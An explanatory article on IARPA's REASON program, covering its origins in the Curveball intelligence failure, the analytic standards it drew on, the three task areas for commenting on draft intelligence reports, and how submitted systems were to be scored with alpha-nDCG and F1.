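# IARPA's REASON program: origins, solicitation and design

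## Why IARPA wanted automatic comments on draft intelligence reports

REASON (Rapid Explanation, Analysis and Sourcing Online) is a research program of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the agency that funds high-risk research for the US intelligence community. IARPA announced the program in late 2022 and called for proposals in March 2023. It wanted software that reads an intelligence analyst's draft report and comments on its evidence and reasoning, roughly as a grammar checker comments on sentences.

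IARPA belongs to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies. It pays outside research teams, which it calls performers, to work on unsolved problems. Rieber (2015) explained in *CREATE Proposers' Day*, a briefing for applicants to an earlier program, that IARPA's programs run for three to five years and include independent tests of whatever the teams build. The agency is still active. In July, Edwards (2026) reported in *IARPA Launches Solutions Marketplace to Streamline Industry Engagement* that it had opened an online platform to connect companies with the intelligence agencies' needs.

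### What an analytic report contains

Analysts answer policymakers' questions in documents called analytic reports. In one slide, Rieber analyzes a passage from a January 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq, a joint assessment by US intelligence agencies. The main claim was that Iraqi security forces would struggle to take on much more responsibility over the next 12 to 18 months. As evidence, the estimate cited sectarian divisions, shortages of personnel and equipment, and units that had refused to serve away from home. It also acknowledged that the forces had made real improvements, which counts against the claim.

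IARPA's *Broad Agency Announcement (BAA) for Rapid Explanation, Analysis and Sourcing Online (REASON)* (2023), the public call for research proposals, names these parts. Evidence is information that supports or opposes a judgment. Reasoning is "the stated justification for the judgment". It is strong if it logically substantiates the judgment and weak if it fails to do so or contains logical flaws. In the Iraq passage, the equipment shortages are evidence, and the step from shortages and divisions to a forecast about the next 18 months is reasoning. A reader could accept every fact in the passage and still find the reasoning weak, for instance because the improvements might outpace the shortages.

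On its *REASON* page, IARPA describes two difficulties analysts face. One is finding all the relevant evidence in a growing mass of uncertain and conflicting material, some of it classified. The other is making well-reasoned judgments under uncertainty.

### The Curveball case

IARPA's article *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (January 2023) gives an example of the kind of failure to avoid. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US agencies judged that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. IARPA wrote that virtually all of the information came from one source, codenamed "Curveball", who was making it up. Analysts discounted or ignored contrary evidence, and policymakers never heard about the signs of fabrication.

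IARPA took this account from the WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), the official inquiry into the failure, which supports it. A foreign intelligence service questioned Curveball, an Iraqi émigré, and passed the results to Washington. He supplied about 100 reports on mobile facilities, and two other sources supplied one each, yet the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002 attributed the judgment to multiple sources. By then analysts also had imagery of a site he had described, which showed a wall across the trailers' supposed path. They discounted the imagery and speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to deceive US intelligence. After the invasion, investigators found no evidence of any mobile production system.

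A CIA division chief told the WMD Commission that a representative of the foreign intelligence service had called Curveball a possible fabricator months before Secretary of State Colin Powell used Curveball's material at the United Nations in February 2003. The division chief also recalled warning the CIA's deputy director, who did not remember any such meeting. The commission found no evidence that CIA leaders had passed the doubts to Powell.

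The CIA's analysts already knew about the wall, so a tool that found it for them would have added nothing. A comment on their reasoning might have helped more, by pointing out that the judgment depended on one man, or that "the Iraqis are hiding it" can explain away any contrary evidence. Comments on a draft could not have fixed other causes of the error. The Defense Department's human intelligence service never tried to check Curveball's credibility, and the CIA did not share its internal messages about him with analysts at other agencies. The case illustrates weak reasoning well, but it would be a stretch to say that REASON would have prevented the error.

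### Rules for good analysis

The intelligence community has had written standards for its analysis since 2007. The Belfer Center (2024), a Harvard research center, traces them to the 2004 intelligence reform law, which required ODNI to make someone responsible for the objectivity, timeliness and tradecraft of finished reports. The standards are in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which ODNI revised in January 2015 and approved again in June 2023.

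Under ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the text of the directive, analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. It must also meet nine "tradecraft" standards. Analysts are to:

- describe the quality and credibility of their sources;
- explain uncertainty;
- separate information from assumptions and judgments;
- analyze alternatives;
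- address what matters to the reader;
- argue clearly and logically;
- explain any change from earlier judgments;
- make accurate judgments;
- use visual material where it helps.

The directive defines "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80 percent and "very likely" as 80 to 95 percent. Analysts may not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because confidence concerns the basis for a judgment and likelihood concerns the event. The standard on argumentation requires analysts to acknowledge significant contrary information. The standard on sources encourages them to say which sources matter most to the key judgments, which the 2002 estimate failed to do with Curveball. IARPA tied REASON to the directive in the BAA, singling out sourcing, uncertainty, the distinction between information and assumptions, and logical argument.

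### Analysis of competing hypotheses

A standard describes a good report but not how to produce one, so agencies train analysts in structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step methods for thinking a problem through. One of the best known is analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). The analyst lists all the plausible explanations and checks each piece of evidence against every one of them, looking above all for evidence that counts against an explanation. The analyst then favors the explanation with the least evidence against it.

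Nobody is known to have drawn up such a table for the mobile laboratories in 2002, but a small one would have looked something like this:

| Evidence | Iraq has mobile laboratories and hides them | Iraq has none and the source is inventing them |
|---|---|---|
| One source gives about 100 detailed, plausible reports | Fits | Fits, if he took the details from public material |
| UN inspectors searched for years and found nothing | Fits | Fits |
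| Imagery shows a wall across the trailers' path | Does not fit, unless the wall is a decoy | Fits |

The top two rows do not help to choose between the hypotheses, but a CIA memorandum quoted by the WMD Commission treated the fruitless searches as a sign that the laboratories were "well hidden". The commission remarked that analysts seemed never to have considered that there might be nothing to find. The wall is the only evidence in the table that helps to choose between the hypotheses, and the analysts set it aside.

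An analyst who is already convinced can write "fits" in the bottom row of the table too, by assuming that the wall is a decoy. ACH lets a colleague see that assumption and object to it, but it does not make the analyst give it up.

### Are the techniques too slow, and do they work?

In the BAA, IARPA wrote that many structured techniques take analysts a good deal of extra time "and are therefore not widely used".

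The most direct evidence comes from a RAND Corporation study by Artner, Girven and Bruce, *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*. They interviewed managers and specialists in analytic methods, held a focus group with analysts, and read a sample of finished reports: 29 from the CIA and 14 from the National Intelligence Council, all from July 2014, plus 20 CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency products from the year before. Only a minority of the reports used a structured technique. Almost everyone they interviewed said many analysts found the techniques too time-consuming, especially for work on short deadlines. Advocates answered that using them early saves time later, in editing and coordination.

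The complaint about time is well attested, though Artner and colleagues recorded it as an opinion and did not measure hours. It is harder to say how rare the techniques are, because a brainstorming session or a check of assumptions may leave no trace in the final text, so a count of finished reports can be too low. Use had also grown a great deal since the Iraq failure, and some regional offices relied heavily on the techniques for hard questions. Lack of time also may not fully explain why analysts skip them. Coulthart, a professor at the University at Albany, summed up a small survey at a US fusion center, an office where agencies pool information on threats, by saying that most analysts think the techniques are useful, "just not for them". That attitude could come from lack of time or from analysts' confidence in their own judgment.

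There is even less evidence that the techniques work. In the RAND sample, reports that used one covered a broader range of outcomes and implications than the rest, but analysts may save the techniques for questions that call for broad treatment anyway. The controlled experiments that Artner and colleagues reviewed gave mixed results. Structured hypothesis testing markedly improved analysts' accuracy in one of two experiments published in 2000 and did little in the other. A 2004 experiment by the Mitre Corporation found that ACH reduced confirmation bias, the habit of favoring evidence for what one already believes, only among people with no professional background in intelligence. Other studies found that appointing a devil's advocate sometimes left people more confident in the view being challenged.

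The REASON BAA suggests that some of the comments might come from applying "effective structured analytic techniques" automatically. Automation would save much of the time these techniques take, but it would not show which ones are effective. When the RAND team did its interviews in 2014, no agency it spoke to was routinely measuring their effectiveness.

### From training courses to CREATE

Steven Rieber, the program manager who brought REASON to IARPA, also started from the complaint about time, as he explained in an interview for DefenseScoop's *IARPA to develop novel AI that automatically generates tips*. Rieber has a doctorate in analytic philosophy and taught at a university for some years. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, he decided to change careers and help the intelligence community improve its methods. He has never been an analyst, but he joined the ODNI unit responsible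 for analytic integrity and standards, where he developed training courses and led analysts through structured techniques. The analysts told him that the methods took time they did not have, and he could see this for himself. He said he moved to IARPA to develop methods that would require much less of them.

His earlier attempt was CREATE (Crowdsourcing Evidence, Argumentation, Thinking and Evaluation), which began in January 2017 and was due to run for four and a half years. In his 2015 briefing Rieber argued that setting out an argument's structure makes it easier to spot unstated assumptions and weigh objections, but that analysts seldom do so because it takes too long. He proposed dividing the labor among many people working on the same argument online, so that each could contribute only where he or she had something to add.

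Four universities built systems for CREATE. *Co-Arg* (Boicu, Marcu and colleagues, 2018) describes the one from George Mason University. In its worked example, a canister of radioactive cesium-137 has gone missing from a company. One team member suggests that somebody stole it, misplaced it or lost it. Another deletes "lost", which the other hypotheses already cover, and adds the possibility that a project inside the company is using the canister without having checked it out. The members vote on the wording, sketch an argument for each hypothesis, attach evidence and rate its credibility. This joint stage takes 40 percent of the time. For the rest, each member works alone, splitting each hypothesis into smaller ones until the evidence bears on them directly.

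Co-Arg then works out how far each item of evidence supports a hypothesis. The user estimates the item's credibility, which is the probability that it is true, and its relevance, which is the probability that the hypothesis holds if the item is true. The support it gives, its "inferential force", is the smaller of the two:

force = min(credibility, relevance)

Suppose a source with a good record reports that a sect has a member with a chemistry degree. The report is very likely true (80 to 95 percent). But the degree makes it only likely (55 to 70 percent) that the sect has the expertise to make chemical weapons, so the report supports that hypothesis only as "likely", however trustworthy the source.

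Once the argument is complete, a component called the Analytics Assistant checks it. In the cesium example, it warns the user of possible confirmation bias because every argument and every piece of evidence attached to the theft hypothesis is favorable. This is an automatic comment on reasoning, much like those REASON would later seek. But the software could produce it only after someone had entered the whole argument as a diagram, and crowdsourcing divided that work among more people without eliminating it. Volunteers had to learn a theory of evidence and a way of diagramming it within a couple of hours, which Boicu and colleagues call a significant challenge.

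The Co-Arg paper lists the criteria for judging users' reports but gives no scores. Syracuse University's team did publish a comparison, in which each participant solved problems either unaided, with a conventional technique whose steps come in a fixed order, or with TRACE, the team's own more flexible system. The TRACE users reasoned best. The participants were members of the public with at least a bachelor's degree, recruited through an online marketplace for small jobs, so the result may not apply to professional analysts. Still, it suggests that a method that adapts to how people already work has an advantage over one that prescribes each step.

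### What REASON changed

REASON went further in that direction and did away with the crowd. A single analyst would write in ordinary prose, as before, and the software would find further evidence, assess the reasoning and write comments. Rieber had listed advanced natural language processing as out of scope for CREATE, but REASON depended on it because the software had to extract the argument from the analyst's own sentences.

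IARPA promised in the BAA that the comments would come "with no additional effort from analysts". Producing the comments would take no effort from analysts, but reading them and following up evidence against their conclusions would still take time. An analyst with a deadline may well ignore a tool that comments too often.

Rieber found the comparison with grammar checkers useful but thought it made the task look easier than it was. He told DefenseScoop that grammar and spelling have formal rules, while there are none for evidence and logic in real-life reasoning on complex issues. He asked for comments rather than finished reports because software that wrote intelligence reports by itself would have to be nearly perfect, whereas an analyst can throw away a bad suggestion.

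### Beyond forecasting

Some of IARPA's best-known earlier research dealt with forecasts. In its Aggregative Contingent Estimation program, a team led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers of the University of Pennsylvania combined many people's predictions and, by Rieber's account, beat the control groups by more than 50 percent. Forecasts suit this kind of research because they can be scored once the outcome is known. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecaster's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event occurs and 0.64 if it doesn't.

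Much of what analysts write is not a forecast, though. One practice question for CREATE was why a finance minister had resigned, and no later event is sure to reveal the answer. Every analytic report contains evidence and reasoning, whether or not it predicts anything, so REASON would apply more broadly than earlier research on accurate forecasting, as IARPA noted in the BAA. CREATE had already moved some way in this direction, with plans to rate the quality of reasoning on every question and accuracy only where there was a forecast to check.

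The wider scope made success harder to measure. In November 2021, more than a year before the BAA, Rieber had issued a request for information, IARPA's *Methods for Evaluating Analytic Quality of Reasoning* (2021). He wanted measures, objective if possible, that would work for reports with and without forecasts, including cases where the truth "may never be known". He also asked how closely expert judges agree with one another, how long it takes to train them, and how to distinguish good reasoning from good writing.

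## What the software had to do with a draft report

Every REASON system had three jobs, which IARPA called task areas: find evidence, assess reasoning and write comments. In the BAA, IARPA required each team to build all three into one working system. In April 2023 IARPA published answers to 168 questions from prospective applicants, settling many details, such as how much evidence a system could return and which language models it could use.

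An invented example shows how the jobs fit together. Suppose an analyst has written this draft about two imaginary countries, citing a news article for each fact:

> Ardia will very likely invade Borea within three months. It has moved 60,000 troops to the border since March. In May its president called Borea "a mistake of history". Ardia also massed troops before it seized Borea's northern province in 2009. No government pays for such a deployment without intending to use it.

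The first sentence is the judgment, the next three give evidence, and the last supplies most of the reasoning.

### Finding evidence the draft missed

In task area 1, a system had to look for evidence that the draft did not cite, whether it supported or opposed the judgment. It had to return up to eight items in order of importance, or report that it had found nothing new. IARPA told an applicant that the limit of eight applied to the whole report, not to each claim. Each item had to be a specific passage rather than a whole document, but IARPA had not yet decided whether a passage meant a sentence, a paragraph or something else.

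All the evidence had to come from the corpus, a fixed collection of documents. Applicants asked how many terabytes it would hold, and IARPA replied only that they could assume at least 25 years of output from at least 20 major, reputable media outlets. If each outlet published 100 articles a day, the total would be about 18 million. The corpus would also contain publicly available documents resembling analytic reports, possibly including some declassified ones. IARPA planned to keep adding new material and had no plans to remove the sports or arts pages.

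For the Ardia draft, a good system might return something like this:

| Rank | Passage | Effect on the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A feature on the border region recalls that Ardia massed troops there in 2013 and 2017 and withdrew them both times | Against |
| 2 | A business article mentions that the army has sent 20,000 reservists home for the harvest | Against |
| 3 | A news report describes field hospitals and blood supplies arriving near the border | For |
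| 4 | Ardia's finance minister says in an interview that the budget has no room for a war | Against, but weakly |

An ordinary search would probably miss some of these. A search for the draft's own words will mostly find more articles about the troops and the president's speech, and the article about the harvest may never mention Borea. To find it, a system has to work out what else would be true if Ardia were not about to invade, and then search for that. It also has to avoid listing eight accounts of the same troop trains, since IARPA said it would give less credit for redundant items.

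One applicant offered software that could also tell analysts what further evidence would strengthen or weaken a claim, which would help agencies decide what information to collect. For Ardia, that might be evidence of whether the troops have enough fuel and ammunition for a long campaign. IARPA answered that systems could cite only what was in the corpus, although teams could use other data for training. With a fixed collection, testers can look up every item a system returns and search the same documents themselves. But the rule also kept useful advice about missing evidence out of task area 1, and the most important fact about an invasion may not have appeared in any newspaper.

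### Telling good reasoning from good writing

In task area 2, the system identifies up to eight strengths and weaknesses in the draft's reasoning. An applicant asked whether it might be better to list eight weaknesses, since the strengths were already strong. IARPA replied that the limit was eight in total and that the scoring would treat both alike. Identifying strengths is also useful because an analyst cutting a draft to one page needs to know which parts to keep.

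The BAA required systems to "distinguish between apparent and real strengths and weaknesses". Three applicants asked what this meant, and all three got the same reply, that a passage can be well written or persuasive without being well reasoned. One of them had also asked how the government would draw the line objectively, which the reply did not explain. IARPA had asked researchers much the same question in its 2021 request for information.

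The last sentence of the Ardia draft rules out a bluff without giving a reason. It is short and confident and seems to clinch the argument, but governments do pay for deployments they don't intend to use, to frighten a neighbor into concessions or to train their troops.

Hedged wording can also be mistaken for weak reasoning. The intelligence community's analytic standards require analysts to explain their uncertainty, so the analyst might write, "We judge that the president may want concessions, though we have only two speeches to go on." One applicant complained that phrases such as "we judge that" and "may" made the reasoning in analytic reports seem fallacious. Software that marked down every hedge would push analysts toward overconfidence.

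The draft also mentions only one earlier occasion when Ardia massed troops, and that one ended in an attack. The build-ups in 2013 and 2017 did not, so Ardia attacked after one build-up in three, or 33 percent, while "very likely" means at least 80 percent. Three cases are far too few to settle the probability, and this build-up may well be different, but the draft needs to explain why.

A system could find that weakness only by using what it had found in task area 1. Applicants noticed that it is hard to judge an argument without seeing the evidence, and hard to know what evidence to look for without knowing where the argument is weak. IARPA tested the two tasks separately and let each team decide which components the tasks should share.

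IARPA also left open which task area would cover the reliability of sources. It told an applicant that this might belong in task area 2 or 3 and that it would discuss the question once the program began. This is surprising, because IARPA had introduced the program with the story of Curveball. A corpus of articles from reputable newspapers would not have given teams much practice with sources like him.

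Existing software was not close to doing all this. About two months after REASON's deadline for proposals, *Teach Me How to Improve My Argumentation Skills* (Guerraoui, Reisert and colleagues, 2023) surveyed automated feedback on arguments. The survey found that programs could rate an argument but often could not explain why it was poor. Many could label claims and premises, and some could recognize fallacies, though there are over 100 types and a long argument may contain several. The survey calls feedback "shallow" if it only identifies an error and "in-depth" if it brings out the unstated assumptions behind the error. Shallow feedback on the Ardia draft might mark the last sentence as an unsupported claim. Explaining that a bluff would look just the same requires some knowledge of how governments behave.

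### Turning the findings into comments

Task area 3 produces what the analyst sees. The system could start with as many as 16 findings from the other two task areas, a lot for a five-sentence draft, so it had to choose among them. As of April 2023, IARPA had not said how many comments the system could make.

In task area 1, a system did not have to give reasons for suggesting an item of evidence. Once the item appeared in a comment, the comment was supposed to explain it. "See paragraph 6 of the border feature" would leave the analyst to work out why it mattered. A more useful comment might read:

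> "Very likely" may be too strong. Ardia also massed troops here in 2013 and 2017 and withdrew them both times (border feature, paragraph 6). The report could explain why this build-up is different, or lower the probability.

The analyst could then improve the argument by changing "very likely" to "likely" and mentioning the possibility of a bluff. An analyst who knew that Ardia did not set up field hospitals in 2013 or 2017 could instead improve it by keeping the original judgment and adding that fact to the report.

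Rieber described a similar case to DefenseScoop. An analyst who thinks a draft is complete presses a button for comments, one of which points to contrary evidence in a report the analyst had overlooked. The analyst then becomes less confident in the judgment. Rieber admitted that this was a "stylized, dramatic example". He compared the comments to those analysts get from colleagues and supervisors, but said these would arrive instantly and on demand.

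The analyst could revise the draft and ask again. IARPA allowed systems to show their comments in batches. Several applicants wanted their software to learn from which suggestions an analyst accepted. IARPA warned them not to rely on this, because people would use the systems in only one test per phase and no single user would provide enough feedback.

### Software that had to run on its own

REASON systems worked with English text. IARPA excluded the analysis of images, charts and other non-textual material, though a system could find a picture through its caption and show it in a comment. One applicant objected that the analytic standards call for visual material where it helps. IARPA replied that the tests would not cover that standard. The restriction also limited the evidence a system could use. In the Curveball case, the most telling contrary evidence was imagery of a wall, which a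 REASON system could have used only if somebody had described the wall in words.

Each team also had to deliver its whole system in a software container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. The system could not use anything outside the test environment. The test team could then run the same software later on classified documents that the developers would never see. The restriction also matched the conditions in which analysts would use the system, since they generally cannot send a classified draft to a company's server.

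The rule excluded the best-known language models of the time. OpenAI had released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, six days before IARPA issued the BAA, and offered it only as an online service. Applicants asked in several ways whether they could use ChatGPT or GPT-4, and IARPA kept referring them to the container rule. Applicants could include open models such as GPT-J or LLaMA, or versions they had trained further, if they had the necessary rights. Commercial models were acceptable on the same terms, but a team would have needed the vendor's permission and a copy of the model.

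That left applicants with an awkward choice in the seven weeks before proposals were due. Meta had released LLaMA in February for noncommercial research only, which made it a doubtful basis for software that a company would deliver to the government. GPT-J had a permissive license but was almost two years old and much smaller than the largest LLaMA model. A team could build on a weaker model, rely more on older methods of search and argument analysis, or bet that better open models would appear during the program. The last would have been a good bet, because Meta released Llama 2 that July and allowed most companies to use it commercially.

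Proposals also had to specify what computing resources the software would need, as a configuration on Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's cloud service. IARPA would announce the limits on computing power only when the program began, so teams had to plan around a model without knowing how many processors they would have to run it.

The part that analysts used had to run within a word processor, and it did not have to be inside the container. IARPA told teams to assume that it would be an add-in for Microsoft Word. The add-in could call the evidence and reasoning components in the same test environment but could not connect to anything outside that environment.

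### How far the grammar-checker comparison goes

IARPA wrote on its program page that REASON would work "in the same manner as an automated grammar checker". The comparison describes well how analysts would use it. The comments appear where the analyst is already writing, each is about something specific, and the analyst can ignore any of them.

It is less helpful as a description of the problem because, as Rieber noted, reasoning lacks the formal rules of grammar. "The troops was at the border" is ungrammatical whatever the troops are doing. But you can't judge the strength of the inference "The troops are at the border, so Ardia will invade" from its wording alone. It depends on how often Ardia has massed troops without attacking, and on what else an invading army would need.

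Guerraoui and colleagues describe roughly 80 common patterns of argument, called argument schemes, each with critical questions for testing it. For an argument from precedent, one could ask whether the two cases are alike and whether other cases turned out differently. Software could learn to recognize the pattern in the Ardia draft and raise those questions, but to answer them it would still have to find the build-ups of 2013 and 2017.

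The task is not impossible without formal rules, because modern language software can learn a great deal from examples. But it needs good examples, and people agree much more easily on whether a verb is wrong than on whether a forecast is well argued.

The software's mistakes are also more serious than a grammar checker's. A writer can dismiss a bad grammar suggestion at a glance, but an analyst may have to read an old article to find out that it is irrelevant. And if the software misses a problem in a paragraph and makes no comment, a busy analyst may assume the reasoning is sound.

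### Why comments and not finished reports

IARPA ruled out automatic report writing from the start. In its November 2022 program sheet, IARPA limited AI to helping analysts, who would still do the thinking and writing. Rieber's main reason, he told DefenseScoop, was that national security decisions depend on these reports, so an automatic writer would have to be "just about perfect".

Human analysts do not meet that demanding standard. Experienced people wrote the 2002 estimate on Iraq, and it was badly wrong. A fairer test would be whether automated reports contain more or worse errors than analysts' reports. Still, there is reason to ask more of a machine. If every agency used the same system, one flaw could affect hundreds of reports, whereas analysts at different agencies sometimes catch each other's mistakes.

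DefenseScoop also asked Rieber whether REASON might be a step toward systems that wrote full reports faster and more accurately than people. He thought such systems were "still a long way off". The writing tools of the time often made glaring errors, he said, and software would need extraordinary intelligence to compete with analysts who had studied a topic for years. He was more hopeful about REASON itself, telling IARPA in January 2023, for an article on its website, that AI was advanced enough to give the program "a very good chance of becoming a reality".

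The first automated report came sooner than Rieber's answer suggested. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the agency had first used AI to generate an intelligence report in 2025, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) described it as written with no human involvement. Neither account gives the report's subject or compares its accuracy with an analyst's. "Intelligence report" can also mean a write-up of raw information from a source, which is much easier to produce than an assessment of whether one country will invade another. The report therefore does not settle whether software can match an expert analyst's judgment.

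Other uses are closer to what REASON was meant to do. *DIA Expands AI, OSINT Efforts for Cyber Intelligence Missions* (Edwards, 2026) reported in July that the Defense Intelligence Agency has expanded its use of AI to help analysts deal with growing volumes of data. The National Security Agency wants similar help, and its cybersecurity chief expects AI to make tasks that now take days or weeks "much faster", according to *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Sorting through large collections is part of task area 1, though REASON's software also had to decide which side of an argument each passage supported.

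The CIA's plans for AI "coworkers" overlap with REASON even more. Ellis said these tools would compare drafts against tradecraft standards, which is close to task areas 2 and 3. He also said they would help draft key judgments, but that AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts". Semafor reported that the CIA expects to build them into all its analytic platforms within two years. Defense One reported that Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

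Software that drafts key judgments does more than IARPA asked for and weakens the safeguard that Rieber relied on. An analyst could ignore a bad comment about Ardia from REASON's software, leaving the draft unchanged. But if software writes "Ardia will very likely invade" and the analyst doesn't notice that the claim is too strong, the mistake goes into the report. An analyst who starts from a finished sentence may also never ask what else the troops could be doing there.

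CIA leaders seem willing to accept some of that risk. CIA director John Ratcliffe said, "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). Ratcliffe was talking about new technology in general and Rieber about reports that no analyst had written, so the two do not flatly contradict each other. But waiting also carries a risk that Rieber's argument leaves out. Schlickenmaier, a former CIA senior analyst, warns in *Software-Defined Intelligence* that without major changes the intelligence community could become obsolete before it realizes it.

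## How the systems were to be tested

IARPA planned to have an independent test team score the systems in two ways. In most tests, the team would give each system a draft report and grade what it returned, without an analyst taking part. Once in each phase of the program, people would write reports with a system's help, and raters would grade those reports.

### Test cycles and practice problems

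The tests would run in cycles, each with about 25 challenge problems per task area. A problem consisted of material, such as a draft report, and a job for the system to do on it. GovCon Wire's *IARPA Army Issue BAA on Intelligence Analysis Report Program* (2023) put the number of problems at about 20, but IARPA quoted 25 from the BAA in its April 2023 answers to applicants. Every performer's system would get the same problems within a cycle, and the problems would change each cycle so that no team could tune its software to questions it had already seen. The topics could be political, military, social, economic, environmental or diplomatic, and IARPA warned applicants not to expect a single type of report in any cycle.

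Before the first cycle of each kind of test, the performers would receive five practice problems, each with the material a system would get, a mock answer and the test team's marks on that answer. Five examples are enough to show how the test team marks answers but far too few to train software on.

### Scoring the evidence

For task area 1, the search for missing evidence, IARPA chose a measure it called anDCG. When writing a problem, the test team would search the corpus by hand for evidence that the draft left out. Once the systems had answered, raters would judge whether each passage repeated evidence in the draft, how relevant it was, and what category it belonged to. The BAA's example categories for a report about a military invasion were troop movements, leaders' public statements and similar situations in the past. Performers would not see the categories, and their systems would not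 have to label anything.

The name almost certainly refers to α-nDCG, a measure for search engines that Clarke, Kolla and colleagues introduced in *Novelty and Diversity in Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2008). This is an inference, because IARPA withheld the exact formula until the program's kickoff. But it told applicants that relevance came first, redundant items would lose value and an ideal list would form the denominator, all of which fits the published measure. Researchers still use α-nDCG; *FreshStack* (2025), a benchmark for searches of technical documents, uses it to check whether the results cover different facts.

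In the published version, the item at rank k earns a gain for each relevant fact it contains:

gain(k) = Σᵢ J(k, i) × (1 − α)^r(i, k)

J(k, i) is 1 if item k contains fact i and 0 if it doesn't, and r(i, k) is the number of higher-ranked items that contain the same fact. If α is 0, a repeated fact counts in full, and if α is 1, it counts for nothing. The measure then discounts each gain by rank, since a reader needs more effort to get further down the list, and divides the total by the best possible total:

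DCG = Σₖ gain(k) / log₂(k + 1)

α-nDCG = DCG / ideal DCG

Clarke and colleagues treated each fact as either present or absent. IARPA's raters would apparently grade relevance and put each passage in one category. *When Greedy Is Sorting* (Liu, Chen and Yan, 2026) analyzes a version of the measure for that case, in which a passage's gain is its relevance multiplied by (1 − α) once for each higher-ranked passage in the same category.

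Suppose that a system returns three passages for the draft about Ardia, that relevance runs from 0 to 3, and that α is 0.5:

| Rank | Passage | Category | Relevance | Gain | Gain after rank discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ardia massed troops in 2013 and withdrew them | Earlier build-ups | 3 | 3 | 3.00 |
| 2 | Ardia did the same in 2017 | Earlier build-ups | 3 | 1.5 | 0.95 |
| 3 | Field hospitals are arriving near the border | Supplies | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |

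The total is 4.95. The same passages would total 5.01 with the field hospitals second and the 2017 withdrawal third. If nobody has found anything else, that is the ideal list, and the system scores 4.95 / 5.01, or about 0.99.

Now another performer's system finds the article about reservists going home for the harvest. The raters give it a relevance of 3 and put it in a new category, troop movements. The ideal list becomes one of the withdrawals, the reservists and the field hospitals, in that order, for a total of 5.89. The first system's score falls to about 0.84, although its answer hasn't changed.

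IARPA intended the test team's own finds to serve only as a first estimate of the ideal list. The team would then pick the best list from those finds and the results of all the performers. This is sensible because a manual search through 25 years of newspapers is bound to miss things, but it makes a score depend on who else took the test. Performers can compare their scores on the same problem, but 0.84 against strong competitors may reflect better work than 0.99 against weak ones. If nobody finds a piece of evidence, every score will be too high.

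The ideal list would be easy to compute. Liu and colleagues prove that when each item has only one category, ranking the passages within each category, applying the discounts and sorting will produce it. The task can be intractable when items have several facts each.

The details that IARPA held back would affect the results. One applicant asked whether the formula would use relevance or a common variant that raises 2 to the power of relevance and then subtracts 1, which turns a relevance of 3 into 7 and 2 into 3. In the Ardia example, the variant would raise the first score from 0.99 to 1 and lower the second from 0.84 to 0.81. The value of α matters more. If a system returned three accounts of the 2013 withdrawal and nothing else, it would score 1.00 with α at 0, 0.73 at 0.5 and 0.51 at 1. Clarke and colleagues saw a similar effect on 75 sets of questions from a search competition. A technique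 that adds words from the first results to the query beat ordinary search when repetition was not penalized, but lost its advantage when α reached 0.5.

Clarke and colleagues concede that repetition can make a reader more confident that the information is correct, which matters a great deal in intelligence. In 2002, a truly independent second witness to Iraq's mobile laboratories would have been more useful than an article on some new aspect of Iraqi weapons. Unless the raters drew their categories very finely, the formula would score that witness's report no higher than a copy of Curveball's.

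The published formula also does not penalize padding. An irrelevant passage at the end of the list does not change the score, so a system can always return eight passages without losing points, even though the analyst loses time reading the irrelevant ones. If the draft has missed nothing, the ideal total is zero and the score is undefined. An applicant asked how IARPA would handle cases with fewer than eight items, and IARPA said it would explain at kickoff.

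### Who decides what is relevant

Several applicants worried that relevance was subjective. One observed that public statements and analogies are often weak evidence and wanted a theoretical definition of good evidence for the raters to follow. Another asked whether several assessors would repeat each judgment. IARPA replied that the problem's designers and raters would judge relevance qualitatively and might consider the quality of the evidence. It said the test plan would give the details.

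A single rating can change a system's score a lot. If the raters had given the harvest article a relevance of 1, the first system's score would have stayed at 0.99. Such random disagreements largely average out over 25 problems, but a bias the raters share does not. Raters who distrust analogies would mark down every system that looks for precedents, on every problem.

No agreed theory of evidence exists, so IARPA could not reasonably have been expected to provide one. But it could have promised, in a sentence, to have two people rate each passage independently and to report how often they agreed. This is ordinary practice, and IARPA had raised the question in its 2021 request for information.

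### Scoring the reasoning

For task area 2, the test team would list a draft's strengths and weaknesses and compare each system's findings with the list. Precision is the share of the system's findings that are correct, and recall is the share of the listed points that the system found. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either number is low, so a system cannot do well by reporting one safe finding or by guessing at everything.

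An applicant objected that the list of weaknesses would be incomplete. The test team might plant a few in a draft, but any real draft has many more, and a system that reported those would seem wrong. IARPA answered that it would not penalize performers for valid findings missing from the list.

Suppose the list has five points and a system returns eight findings. Four are on the list, two are good points the test team overlooked, and two are mistaken. Strict scoring gives a precision of 4/8, a recall of 4/5 and an F1 of 0.62. If the two extra points count as correct, precision rises to 6/8 and F1 to 0.77.

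The reply deals with precision but leaves recall unclear. If the test team adds the two new points to the list, the system's F1 rises to 0.80, but a rival that found exactly the original five drops from 1 to 0.83. If the team leaves the list alone, the first system gets no recall credit for finding the points the experts missed. The limit of eight findings also caps recall whenever a draft has more than eight valid points, so a system reviewing a draft with 12 could reach at most two-thirds.

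IARPA planned to score the explanations separately, using a measure called Reasoning Explanation Quality. It had not defined the measure by April 2023. Presumably the measure was meant to reward in-depth feedback over shallow feedback.

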